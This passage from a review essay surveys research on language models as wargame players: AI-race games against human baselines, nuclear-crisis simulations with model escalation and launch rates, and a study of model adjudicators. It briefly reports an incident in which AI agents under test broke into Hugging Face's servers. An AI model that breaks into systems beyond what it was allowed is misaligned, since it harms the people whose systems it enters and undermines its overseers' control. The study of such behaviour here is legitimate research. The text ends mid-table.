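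### Newer models and a single class of students

Better models might have closed some of these gaps since 2024. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, four crisis games that graduate students at American universities had played. The games concerned the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students played one country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from a list of three to six.

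In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time, and Gemini and Claude matched them most often. Only three of the games had a second round, and agreement there fell to between 16% and 33%. Picking at random from three to six options would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, so in that round the models did about as well as guessing.

The student decisions used for comparison come from a single run, so the result may be less damning than it sounds. There are 63 of them, all from the first round, or about one for each role and type of action. Nobody knows how often a second class would have agreed with the first. If two classes would agree only half the time, Gemini's 54% matches the first class at least as well as a second class would. Solopova and colleagues could settle this by having another class or two play the same games, which would tell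 them more than adding a seventh model.

The models' stated reasons are also a concern for organisers who want a model to play a hostile power. They focused on stability, coordination and reducing risk, and contained little adversarial reasoning. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game about an Arctic crisis, in which defence attachés from NATO countries played against an off-the-shelf AI system with a little extra prompting. The organisers wanted to know whether the AI could credibly simulate a state. An AI that attachés find credible is useful in a training game, but it can still do things that the real adversary never would.

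### A race with two buttons

Several of these difficulties arise because the games are so rich in detail that it is hard to say what counts as the same decision. An abstract game avoids this problem. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reduces the AI race to two players. In every round, each player chooses Safe or Unsafe development and sees the other's choice only after both have decided.

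Choosing Safe moves a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moves them one and a half. Unsafe also earns more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2.0 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1.0 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever is ahead when it ends wins 100 points, or the two players split them if they are tied.

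At the finish, the winner may suffer a setback that wipes out all of their points. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. A loser doesn't face this risk and keeps the points from each round.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length, at the highest risk, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 7 each. A player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who never does has a 10% risk of losing everything but otherwise wins the whole prize, and can expect about 99 points. Both players therefore do far better if they both choose Safe than if they both choose Unsafe, but each still has a strong reason to choose Unsafe.

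Fernández Domingos and Han expected people to take fewer risks when the maximum was higher, and expected people's attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a gambling task, to predict their choices. They registered both predictions in advance, and neither held up. People chose Unsafe about as often at 90% as at 60%. In an exploratory analysis of 338 players, the state of the race predicted the next choice. Players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so and when they were falling behind, and those who opened with Unsafe kept choosing it more often.

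In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) then had seven language models play the same race. Their team includes both of the original researchers. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, which gave 60 records per model to compare with 340 human records.

### Eleven ways to race

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% to 83%. GPT-5.4-nano nearly matched the human rate, at 54%.

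A player's average is a bad guide to how it plays. Pham and colleagues measured how much each feature of the race helped to predict a player's next choice. The rival's previous move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano, whose choices no other feature predicted well either. Claude Sonnet 5 was far more cautious than people, choosing Unsafe 22% of the time, but the rival's previous move carried 51% of the weight. Claude Sonnet 5 might therefore be more useful than GPT-5.4-nano for studying how races escalate, even though its average doesn't match people's.

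Some of the apparent agreement between humans and models follows from the game's rules, so it isn't evidence that models play like humans. Human winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than human losers, and model winners chose it about 20 points more often than model losers. Unsafe is the only way to get ahead in this game, so the player who chooses it more often always wins.

To compare whole styles of play, the researchers used a program that groups similar sequences of moves without defining strategies in advance. It found eleven patterns among the 760 records and left 13% ungrouped. All eleven occurred among the human players. Three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's records, while two covered all of Claude Opus 5's and two covered 93% of Claude Sonnet 5's.

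A separate grouping, based only on the human players, has four broader types. The table shows how the people and six of the models divide among these types. The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, resembles the other two Google models.

| Players | Unsafe choices, rounds 1 to 5 | Cautious starters | Aggressive starters, who then respond to their rival | Catch-up players | Persisters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
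| Humans | 56% | 39% | 50% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% | 21% | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% | 33% | 3% | 12% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 2% | 78% | 20% | 0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 0% | 83% | 17% | 0% |

Pham and colleagues call the four types a noisy way of organising the data, and the comparison exaggerates the contrast in two ways. First, the human sample is more than five times the size of any model's, so it was more likely to include rare patterns. A pattern that 2% of players follow would be missing from a sample of 60 about 30% of the time, but almost never from a sample of 340. Second, each model played only against itself, so a cautious model had little occasion to show how it would respond to a reckless rival, whereas cautious and reckless people often met each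 other. Races between different models would be a fairer test.

Neither point explains why a model would do nearly the same thing 99 times in 100. Claude Opus 5 came close to following a fixed rule, choosing Unsafe in practically every decision when the maximum risk was low and practically never when it was high.

### A thousand runs of one player

One problem with running a single model many times is that repetition doesn't reduce its bias. A thousand races with GPT-5-nano would still produce Unsafe play about 17% of the time, whereas people choose it more than half the time.

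The loss of spread is also a problem because people often run an ensemble to find out what else could happen. About 6% of people are "persisters", who mostly stick with their own previous choice. Among 50 people, the chance of at least one persister is about 94%. None of the three Gemini models produced one in 60 or more attempts each. An organiser who used these models to look for unusual races would keep missing races with a persister, and their absence would look more significant as the number of runs grew.

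The averages of the seven models differ so much that the correlation between two choices by the same model is about 0.3. The formula for correlated runs then implies that any number of choices by one model gives at most roughly as much information about what language models do in this game as one choice from each of three models picked at random. This estimate assumes that the seven are a fair sample of the models a researcher might use, which is generous, since they come from three companies. Running seven models through 30 races each is still a much better design than running one model through 210.

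Mixing models helps, but it doesn't reproduce human variety either. Together, the seven models would cover most of the range from cautious to reckless, but the proportions would depend on which companies' models the researcher included. If four of the seven had come from Google, the pooled results would have made the race look more dangerous.

### Can the model follow the game?

A model can return a legal move without correctly tracking the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that was not one of the seven, to questions about the rules and the arithmetic of the race.

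| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Score the end of a race | 53% |
| Work out the current state from the history | 37% |
| Update the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

The model would have passed a test of the rules alone, but it could not reliably identify who was ahead, and being ahead or behind is one of the things that influences human players. Its choices in a race may still look sensible, but they can't be a considered response to falling behind if it fails to detect that it has.

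The same small model's choices also depended on the story around the game. When the race was described as a contest over technology, the model made no Unsafe choices at any level of risk. Under other stories with identical rules, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third.

The results don't transfer directly to the seven models in the main comparison. Claude Opus 5 can presumably keep score over nine rounds, but the smallest of the others perhaps can't. Nobody published this check for any of them, so a reader can't tell whether GPT-5.4-nano's erratic play reflects a human-like mixture of motives or confusion. Human exercises have the same problem in a milder form. In one game of Intelligence Rising, a misunderstood rule about secret research helped to start a war. Organisers can ask people about such misunderstandings in the debrief, and a forty-question quiz before play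 would be an easy equivalent for a model.

### What a persona does

The most attractive reason to use language models as players is that they might let organisers control the players' backgrounds, which is hard to do with human players. If assigning a model a persona had the same effect as a human player's background, organisers could replay a crisis with a cabinet of hawks, then one of engineers, then one of party officials from Beijing. The evidence on whether personas have this effect is contradictory.

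Lamparth and colleagues found no significant difference when they changed the simulated players' age, gender and profession, or when they described everyone on the team as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. Hogan and Brennen point to their own hawk and dove personas as a counterexample. Pham and colleagues found much larger effects still when they told models how willing their company's executive was to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

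A difference in set-up probably explains much of this. In the Taiwan game, each persona described a person playing an official with orders from the president, and one model wrote the lines of all six people. In Snow Globe, each leader was a separate player whose persona was its goal. Models seem to follow a goal but make little use of a biography. The models also differ, which complicates this explanation. The Snow Globe team later worked with the CIA on a game in which six people had AI assistants. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the "personalized" assistants behaved surprisingly alike in a trial beforehand. Mistral 7B, a small model the team tested, often drifted towards diplomacy even when its persona called for something else, and larger models kept to their characters better.

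A trait assigned to a simulated player can affect its choices too much as well as too little. Among the people who played the AI race, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to Unsafe play (a correlation of −0.015). The people most and least willing to take risks differed by about five points, well within the range of chance. If a researcher gave each simulated player a risk attitude copied from one of those people, the models' choices would vary a good deal, perhaps as much as the human ones, but because of a trait that hardly affected the humans. A study of which executives are dangerous would then find a strong effect that doesn't exist in people.

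### AI exercises with model players

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of a full AI governance exercise, such as Intelligence Rising or RAND's Robot Insurgency, with language models in place of the human players. The closest work is a simplified version of one exercise and a new game on a similar theme.

Snow Globe's simplified version of HAIWIRE kept the incidents, the complications and the freedom to answer in any way, but replaced the group of players with a single model. An exercise like this is partly meant to let a company's lawyers and engineers discover that they disagree about whether to switch a system off. That disagreement doesn't happen when one model covers both viewpoints in a single well-rounded answer. Hogan and Brennen say the chief benefit of human play is what the players learn, and one-minute games don't provide that, however many are run.

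*AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation*, by David Ghiberdic and Zoe L (2026), presents a new game in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek compete over three one-year turns, each played by one of its own models. The players can message one another and choose up to two of seven actions a turn, such as buying computing power or lobbying their government. Panels of models check the moves and score the results. Ghiberdic and Zoe L ran the game dozens of times under four scenarios. They report that more messaging went with more cooperation, and that a scenario with partial nationalisation made players hoard resources.

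When asked whether the game behaved like Intelligence Rising, they listed several similarities, including blocs along national lines, unequal power, and supply disruptions that slow AI without stopping it. Much of this comes from the game's design. The software ties each company's values to those of its home country, only four companies play, and the designers schedule the supply disruptions. The game also leaves out most of what made the human sessions eventful. Governments don't play, companies can't hide what they do, and the seven available actions don't include safety research, treaties, theft or attacks.

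The casting also makes two results hard to interpret. Claude consistently improved most from its starting position, and DeepSeek kept becoming more open and democratic, contrary to the values the designers had given it. Either result could come from the model or from the company's place in the game. Rotating the models through the four roles would separate these explanations and require only a trivial change to the software, whereas human players would have to come back for three more afternoons.

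A faithful rerun of Intelligence Rising would be a harder and more useful test. It could keep the dice and technology tree, and several different models could take turns in each of the four teams, but the free-form moves would need a referee whose rulings people had checked. The results could be compared with 43 games played by people, in which no team delayed its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns. If the models waited in half their games, they would be poor substitutes for people on the question that matters most in that exercise. If they never waited, the organisers could change the scoring so that teams also value a rival's safe AI, run a few hundred games, and see whether any team waits then.

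Researchers would still need to check that result with people, but only for the one change that made a difference. Using models to choose which version of a game to run with people requires much less of them than using them to replace the human session. Models are also fairly well suited to showing that something is possible. If a model finds a way around a treaty's inspections, the finding doesn't depend on how closely the model resembles a diplomat, and a few experts can judge in an hour whether a real government could do the same.

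## Nuclear crises played only by language models

Exercises in which language models play every side are the easiest to repeat, and several teams have used them to study whether models escalate nuclear crises, meaning that they raise the level of conflict when they could have held steady or backed down. Three of these teams got very different results, and more runs alone would not have resolved the disagreement.

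### Eight nations and fourteen days

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) built a game with eight invented nations, all played by the same model. They ran it with five models, now several generations old. One, GPT-4-Base, was GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

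On each of 14 days, every nation wrote its private reasoning and then chose up to three actions from a menu of 27, which ranged from disarmament to a full nuclear attack. The prompt told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences. Games began with either a neutral situation, an invasion, or a cyberattack. Each model played each scenario ten times, for 150 games in all.

The researchers gave −2 points for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. A nation's escalation score is the total for its actions that day. The table shows the neutral scenario.

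| Model | Average escalation score | Nuclear share of all actions | Nuclear actions per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 ± 2.2 | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 ± 2.9 | 0.21% | 1.2 |
| Claude 2 | 4.8 ± 1.6 | 0% | 0 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.4 ± 0.6 | 0.20% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 ± 3.0 | 7.1% | 20.4 |

No model significantly de-escalated over the two weeks in any scenario. Scores also varied a good deal among the ten games in a set. Judging by the ± figures, a single GPT-3.5 game typically scored about five points above or below the average of 21, and in some games the score rose by more than half in one day.

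The eight nations played by GPT-3.5 averaged more than one nuclear action per game, since they took nearly 600 actions per game and 0.21% of them were nuclear. Rivera and colleagues call nuclear use rare, which is true as a share of actions. We can't tell from the average whether nuclear actions occurred in most games or were concentrated in a few.

### Twenty-one games on a thirty-step ladder

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play a crisis between two fictional superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21. In each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible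 actions formed a ladder from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the kind meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened strategic strikes, which would destroy cities. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that occasionally moved an action up the escalation ladder by accident, after GPT-5.2 had chosen something slightly less extreme. The same rule may have caused some of the tactical strikes, since a tactical strike is one step above a nuclear threat.

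The 95% is a share of games and the 0.21% is a share of actions, so they don't show that models became hundreds of times more aggressive between 2024 and 2026. A small chance per decision adds up over a game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn. If each decision had a 1% chance of being a nuclear strike, about a quarter of such games would include one.

Several rules also favoured escalation. The side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points ended the game. Once either side had used a tactical weapon, threats against cities earned much more territory. Payne hid the numbers from the models, but they could see the territory move, and GPT-5.2 once called territory "the only victory metric". Some briefings encouraged escalation more directly, and in one, both sides read that whoever struck first would probably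 survive and that success required decisive nuclear action.

The only game without nuclear use was GPT-5.2 against itself. In 40 turns, neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini were threatening each other's cities within 16 turns.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a scenario had a deadline. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and seldom used nuclear weapons in them, but in the eight games with a deadline it used them every time and won six. Payne concedes that he can't fully isolate the effect of the deadline, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines.

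### Two crises with a way out and one without

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected the same result but did not find it at first. Both work at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Their models played Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute, and described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

In the first set-up, the players chose their own aims, and they held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, without demonstrations. In the third, the designers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

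League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the objectives a game sets. They played each set-up only a few times, which they say can't settle the question. Unlike Payne's game, theirs left the players' goals open and had no menu, and they don't know which difference mattered.

If they played each set-up three times and the results were unanimous, the contrast between the second and third would arise by luck about one time in 20 if the instruction made no difference. That is decent evidence about this game with this model, but weaker evidence about why Payne's models escalated. The results do show that free-form moves don't prevent nuclear use, because the players in the third set-up had them too.

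### Text, temperament or rules

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear wargames, blame the training text. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that the classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, while far less has been written about ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials voice their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them.

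Rivera and colleagues had suggested something similar as an untested hypothesis. One of them, Jacquelyn Schneider, who also led the human cyber-nuclear games, told Politico, "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," referring to the general who complained that the Pentagon's Vietnam games undervalued airpower. According to The Decoder, she added that nobody really knows why.

Payne puts more weight on each model's disposition. He suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, and that the prospect of certain defeat can overcome that restraint. Panda and Reddie describe his hypothesis as the opposite, that this training makes models escalate.

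The third explanation, which League and Dawson raise, is that the game itself produces the escalation through its goals and menu of moves. Each explanation predicts a different result when researchers change one factor and hold the rest fixed.

| Comparison | If disposition matters most | If training text matters most | If the game matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several models play one game | Large differences | Small differences, since the models learned from much the same writing | Small differences |
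| One model plays with and without a set goal | Little change | Little change | Large change |
| One model chooses from a menu or writes its own moves | Little change | Little change | Large change |
| One model reasons in different languages | Little change | Possibly a large change | Little change |

### What the comparisons show so far

Two studies from August 2026 make some of these comparisons. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) fixed nine rounds of a crisis in advance and had each model decide only the tenth. The model advised a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. The prompt said the leadership expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. Nine models made the decision 30 times in each of four languages and three situations. The table gives launch rates for five of the models.

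| Model | Evenly matched, English | Evenly matched, Japanese | Already winning, English | Already winning, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 17% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

Launch rates ranged from 0% to 100% with the same game, goal and menu, so the game can't be the whole explanation. But a model's disposition doesn't reliably carry over to other games. GPT-5.2, the most restrained model in Payne's games without a deadline, launched nearly every time here, even when it was already winning.

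The language results give some support to the training-text explanation. When Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Claude Sonnet to reason in Japanese, the model's launch rate in the winning position fell from 93% to 37%. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral harms that were not in the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses on their victims, but nobody outside the companies can check what text they trained the models on. Five of the nine models launched at similar rates in every language, although their training data presumably included much of the same Japanese text.

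A minor instruction also had a large effect in the experiment. In the winning position, Claude Sonnet launched 40% of the time under the ordinary English prompt. Adding a sentence that told it to do all its reasoning in English raised the rate to 93%.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models about 151 written scenarios, 76 of them on escalation. The models answered every version of every scenario five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, the options were not to escalate, to threaten conventional or nuclear force, or to use it. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers.

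The evidence on goals is mixed but leans the same way as League and Dawson's third set-up. When Rivera and colleagues removed the nations' goals, GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions, but no model's average escalation score changed significantly. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying the state's survival was at risk and a strategic nuclear strike was possible, which raised the share of nuclear choices by four to eight percentage points for three of the eight models. Those sentences raise the stakes without giving the model an objective, much as Red's new weapons did in the second Livermore set-up, where nothing escalated. An explicit objective may matter more than high stakes, but no team has compared the two directly.

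The menu of options seems to matter less, at least for single questions. Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added. The models picked it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and in 28 of 72 answers on other nuclear topics. Most of the alternatives they wrote were close to their usual choice, with conditions attached. The menu in Payne's games included eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. A shortage of peaceful options therefore doesn't explain the escalation there, although the rule that the less aggressive side lost territory might.

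The training text is the hardest of the three explanations to test, because researchers can't change what a commercial model was trained on. They could instead take a model with downloadable weights, train it further on writing about de-escalation and war termination, and have it replay the same crises. Panda and Reddie urge strategists to write more about restraint, partly to influence future models. This experiment would show whether such writing is likely to have that effect.

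### A thumb on the scale

Running the games thousands of times would not settle the question, because every copy of a model shares the same bias. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise figure that is still a few ounces too heavy.

The benchmark results show how misleading that precision could be. With 1,000 independent answers from GLM, a researcher would get a 95% interval of about 20% to 26% for the rate of nuclear choices. A colleague who used ERNIE would get about 6% to 10%. Both could report a narrow margin of error for "how often AI chooses nuclear options", but their intervals would be far apart.

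Repetition is still necessary, because a single answer is unreliable too. In the escalation scenarios, a model's five answers to the same prompt all agreed only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. In 24% of cases, the five answers included both a nuclear threat or strike and something milder. Jensen and colleagues conclude that a single run can't characterise a model. Consistency doesn't imply restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these prompts and also chose nuclear use most often.

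Comparing models exposes a bias only if the models differ in it, and models that all learned from the same lopsided literature would share its bias. League and Dawson therefore want to check models against outside standards such as the mathematically best strategy in a simple game, historical crises or human play. Each has drawbacks. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, and a model may repeat history instead of reasoning about it. In Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the situation on the board.

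They propose three studies, in this order:

1. Find the source of escalation with one fixed version of one model and one scenario, varying whether the players write their own moves or use a menu, and whether they choose their own goals or receive them. They think a few hundred runs would do.
2. Start from accurate historical scenarios and change them step by step, to find the point at which a model stops reciting and starts responding to the game.
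3. Repeat both studies with many models, to see whether the findings hold for language models in general.

The first study is cheap and tests the right things. With 400 runs, 100 for each combination of goals and move format, it would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points from either factor. It would be much less likely to detect whether a menu matters only when the game also sets a goal, because that effect would have to be about 28 points to be as easy to detect.

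The design's weakness is that it uses only one model. If that model were like Claude Opus, which never launched in the evenly matched English crisis, or GPT-5.2, which almost always did, the researchers might conclude that goals hardly matter. Splitting the same 400 runs among four models would still test the average effect of goals and menus, and would show whether those effects depend on the model. It would also be worth adding a version without the rule that rewards the more aggressive side, because varying the move format and the stated goal doesn't test that rule's effect.

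### Whose decisions are these?

Panda and Reddie consider it a category error to treat games played only by models as wargames. In their view, wargames are a way to study how people think under pressure, and a game between models is informative only about models. They think AI is better used to write scenarios, help human players think through an opponent's replies, and analyse notes afterwards.

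League and Dawson agree that such games reveal much more about models than about how people would fight a war. But they want the definition to cover any decision-maker, because they expect future crises to involve people working with AI. If a president's advisers use a model, its habits become part of the crisis. On this view, a thousand runs of one model are useful even if its biases skew the results, provided the advisers use the same model in a similar way.

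Payne makes the most ambitious claim, that models could become a powerful tool for exploring how crises unfold once researchers know where the models' reasoning matches human reasoning. He also reports that his games support classic ideas about nuclear strategy, including Thomas Schelling's ideas about credible commitments and Herman Kahn's idea that a side can gain the upper hand by being more willing to escalate.

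That support is weaker than it looks, because the models were almost certainly trained on Schelling and Kahn or on a great deal of writing based on them. A model that talks about gaining the upper hand through escalation may be doing what the French army did in the Napoleonic games. The rules also built Kahn's idea into the scoring, since the side that escalated further gained territory. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from a British defence think tank, makes a more modest claim. Its author gives a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human exercises, and uses it to explore possible wars, not to predict them.

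Jensen and colleagues have no human baseline for their questions, and they suggest collecting experts' answers to the same scenarios. Each scenario would need answers from many experts, and some experts would have to answer twice, a few weeks apart. Otherwise we couldn't tell whether a model that contradicts itself on more than half of the escalation prompts is less consistent than a person.

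## The Long Game Project: the same moves judged again by different referees

Payne's rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further. In the Pentagon's Vietnam games, the umpires decided that bombing failed, and in the AI Futures Project's "Optimal China" session, a facilitator decided that persuasion by AIs worked very well. Each decision shaped the ending, but nobody had a different adjudicator judge the same moves to see whether the ending would change.

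In October 2026, Epstein took 378 moves from nine finished games and had new adjudicators rule on each one, keeping the original die rolls (*Thumb on the scale*).

### The adjudicator as a player

Downes-Martin (2011) had already argued in *Adjudication* that adjudicators are players, and often the dominant ones, which suggests that the choice of adjudicator should matter a great deal. He contrasts new kinds of conflict with ordinary battles, where physics and the statistics of past fighting give a range of possible results. The adjudicator of an ordinary battle only has to pick one, by rolling dice or by choosing the result that confronts the players with the problem the sponsor wants to study.

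There are no such statistics for information wars during regional nuclear conflicts, because few if any have taken place. The adjudicator must therefore decide what could happen as well as what did happen, and then what each team learns about it. An AI race poses the same difficulty. Adjudicators don't necessarily understand these situations better than the players do, and Downes-Martin wonders why the organisers didn't ask the adjudicators' advisers to play if they are the better experts. He also cites psychological research in which unskilled people overrated their ability, and suspects that senior experts ruling on unfamiliar problems will be confident without being right.

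Pete Pellegrino, who led adjudication at the US Naval War College, told a meeting of wargamers that experts who rule by judgement still follow internal rules, which they build from experience that varies dramatically from person to person (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022, in *War Gaming Research Forum*). These experts also work fast. Players in one of the college's large games submitted an average of 683 orders per move, and a typical schedule leaves about two hours for ruling.

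Downes-Martin recommends that analysts record what adjudicators believe and do, and study them as they study the players. In the published version, *Adjudication* (2013), he also criticizes treating the players' decisions as the main product of a game. He thinks people can't predict what they would decide in other circumstances, so their decisions in a game are a poor guide to real ones. Green's role-plays are evidence against this, since they matched the real decision more often than not. But nobody adjudicated them, so they don't weaken the argument about adjudicators.

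### Nine scripted games about a real break-in

The exercise Epstein used concerns an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The players deal with the aftermath and with what investigators can prove about the agents' motives. Establishing those motives was hard in reality too. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, had over a thousand very long transcripts to examine and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

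Epstein's consultancy, the Long Game Project, had already published the exercise with four findings. The consultancy runs exercises to help institutions plan and make decisions, and describes this work in *free tabletop exercising course and resources*. The seven roles are the lab whose agents broke in, the platform they attacked, a regulator, competing AI companies, the investigators, the sceptics and the AI agents that succeed the ones involved. A game has six turns of one month each. The three versions of the game differ in what the actors accept as proof of the agents' intentions: the agents' written reasoning, their behaviour alone, or their reasoning backed by a second source. The consultancy played each version with three different sequences of die rolls, which makes nine games of 42 moves each.

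A fixed script supplies every move, so no player ever reacts to a ruling. This is unrealistic, but in a live game a different ruling in the second turn could lead players to change their plans, and nobody could then tell whether a difference in the fifth turn came from the adjudicator or from the players. The drawback is that the study measures an adjudicator's effect on individual rulings, not on a whole game.

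For each move, the script gives the player's own estimate of the odds of success, a list of pros and cons, and the effects of success. The adjudicator sets a target number and a bonus or penalty, and the move succeeds if a 20-sided die plus the bonus reaches the target. Epstein compared four methods:

- **Fixed rules.** A formula turns the player's odds into a target, and the pros and cons into a bonus. No judgement is involved.
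- **Adjustable rules.** A language model starts from the formula's numbers and may change them within limits, giving its reasons.
- **Free judgement.** A language model sets the numbers itself and treats the player's odds as one more claim.
- **A panel.** Four models from different companies judge freely and separately, and the median of their odds decides.

The single adjudicators were Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6 joined them on the panel.

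### One roll of 10, two results

Under the fixed rules, the target is (100 − the stated percentage) ÷ 5, plus 1. A player who gives a move a 60% chance therefore needs 9 or higher, which comes up on a 20-sided die 60% of the time. The bonus is the number of pros minus the number of cons, capped at three in either direction, with an adjustment for the player's resources.

In Epstein's example, a player states odds of 60% and the die shows 10. The rules set the target at 9 and add 2 to the roll, so the total of 12 succeeds. Gemini, judging freely, sets the target at 12 and adds nothing, so the same roll fails.

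One ruling requires a roll of at least 7 and the other at least 12, so the chances of success are 70% and 45%. The results differ only on rolls from 7 to 11, which come up a quarter of the time. On any other roll, nobody would have noticed the disagreement. In general, the chance that two rulings produce different outcomes on the same roll equals the gap between their chances of success, so counting changed outcomes also gives a rough measure of how far apart the adjudicators' odds were.

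The fixed rules are not neutral either. On average, the players put their chances at 58.5%, but the formula gave them 74.3%, partly because it rewards a longer list of pros than cons. It also relies on the player's own estimate of the odds. A live player who claimed 90% instead of 60% would need to roll at least a 3 instead of at least a 9. Nobody could exploit this in the scripted games, but the organisers of a live exercise would have to prevent it. The rigid method in the Naval War College's tradition uses tables based on data that don't depend on what the player claims.

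### Asking the same model twice

The *noise floor* is the share of rulings that an adjudicator changes when it rules on the same moves again. Epstein had Opus and Gemini rule again about six weeks later, and also compared them with each other. The table shows how many outcomes changed, with 95% intervals for the reruns.

| Comparison | Adjustable rules | Free judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 against itself | 2.9% (1.3% to 4.9%) | 15.9% (12.6% to 18.9%) |
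| Gemini 3.1 Pro against itself | 6.1% (3.7% to 8.5%) | 13.5% (10.8% to 16.4%) |
| Opus 5 against Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 17.5% |

As Epstein says, we should expect a model that starts from a rulebook's number to vary less than one that starts from nothing. The size of the difference is the useful result. A model that judged freely reversed about one outcome in seven when it read the same move a second time. By the argument about odds, its two estimates of a move's chances typically differed by around 15 percentage points.

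Opus reversed itself less often than Gemini, even though Opus kept the formula's target on 16% of moves and Gemini on 93%. Repeating the rulebook's number therefore does not fully explain the greater stability under adjustable rules.

Most of the apparently large difference between the two companies' models in the bottom row is noise. Two identical adjudicators would disagree with each other about as often as each disagrees with itself. Epstein therefore compares the disagreement between the two models with the average of their noise floors, which is 4.4% under adjustable rules and 14.7% under free judgement. Changing the model added about three points under either method, and nine games are too few to rule out a true difference of zero. The choice of method mattered more than the choice between these two models.

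The figures describe the models as an ordinary user would find them, because Epstein left their settings at the providers' defaults. He did not record those settings or the exact model versions, so some of the change over six weeks could come from provider updates.

A noise floor of this size would have large effects in a live game. Players make about seven moves a turn (42 over six turns). If the same model freely judged the first turn twice, and each outcome had a 15% chance of changing, at least one of the seven results would differ 68% of the time. Two groups that began with the same moves would then usually face different situations by the second turn. With a noise floor of 3%, that would happen only 19% of the time.

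### Forty changes and eight extra successes

Under the fixed rules, 271 of the 378 moves succeeded. The other methods gave similar totals but often chose different moves.

| Adjudicator | Successes | Outcomes changed from the fixed rules | Net change in successes |
|---|---|---|---|
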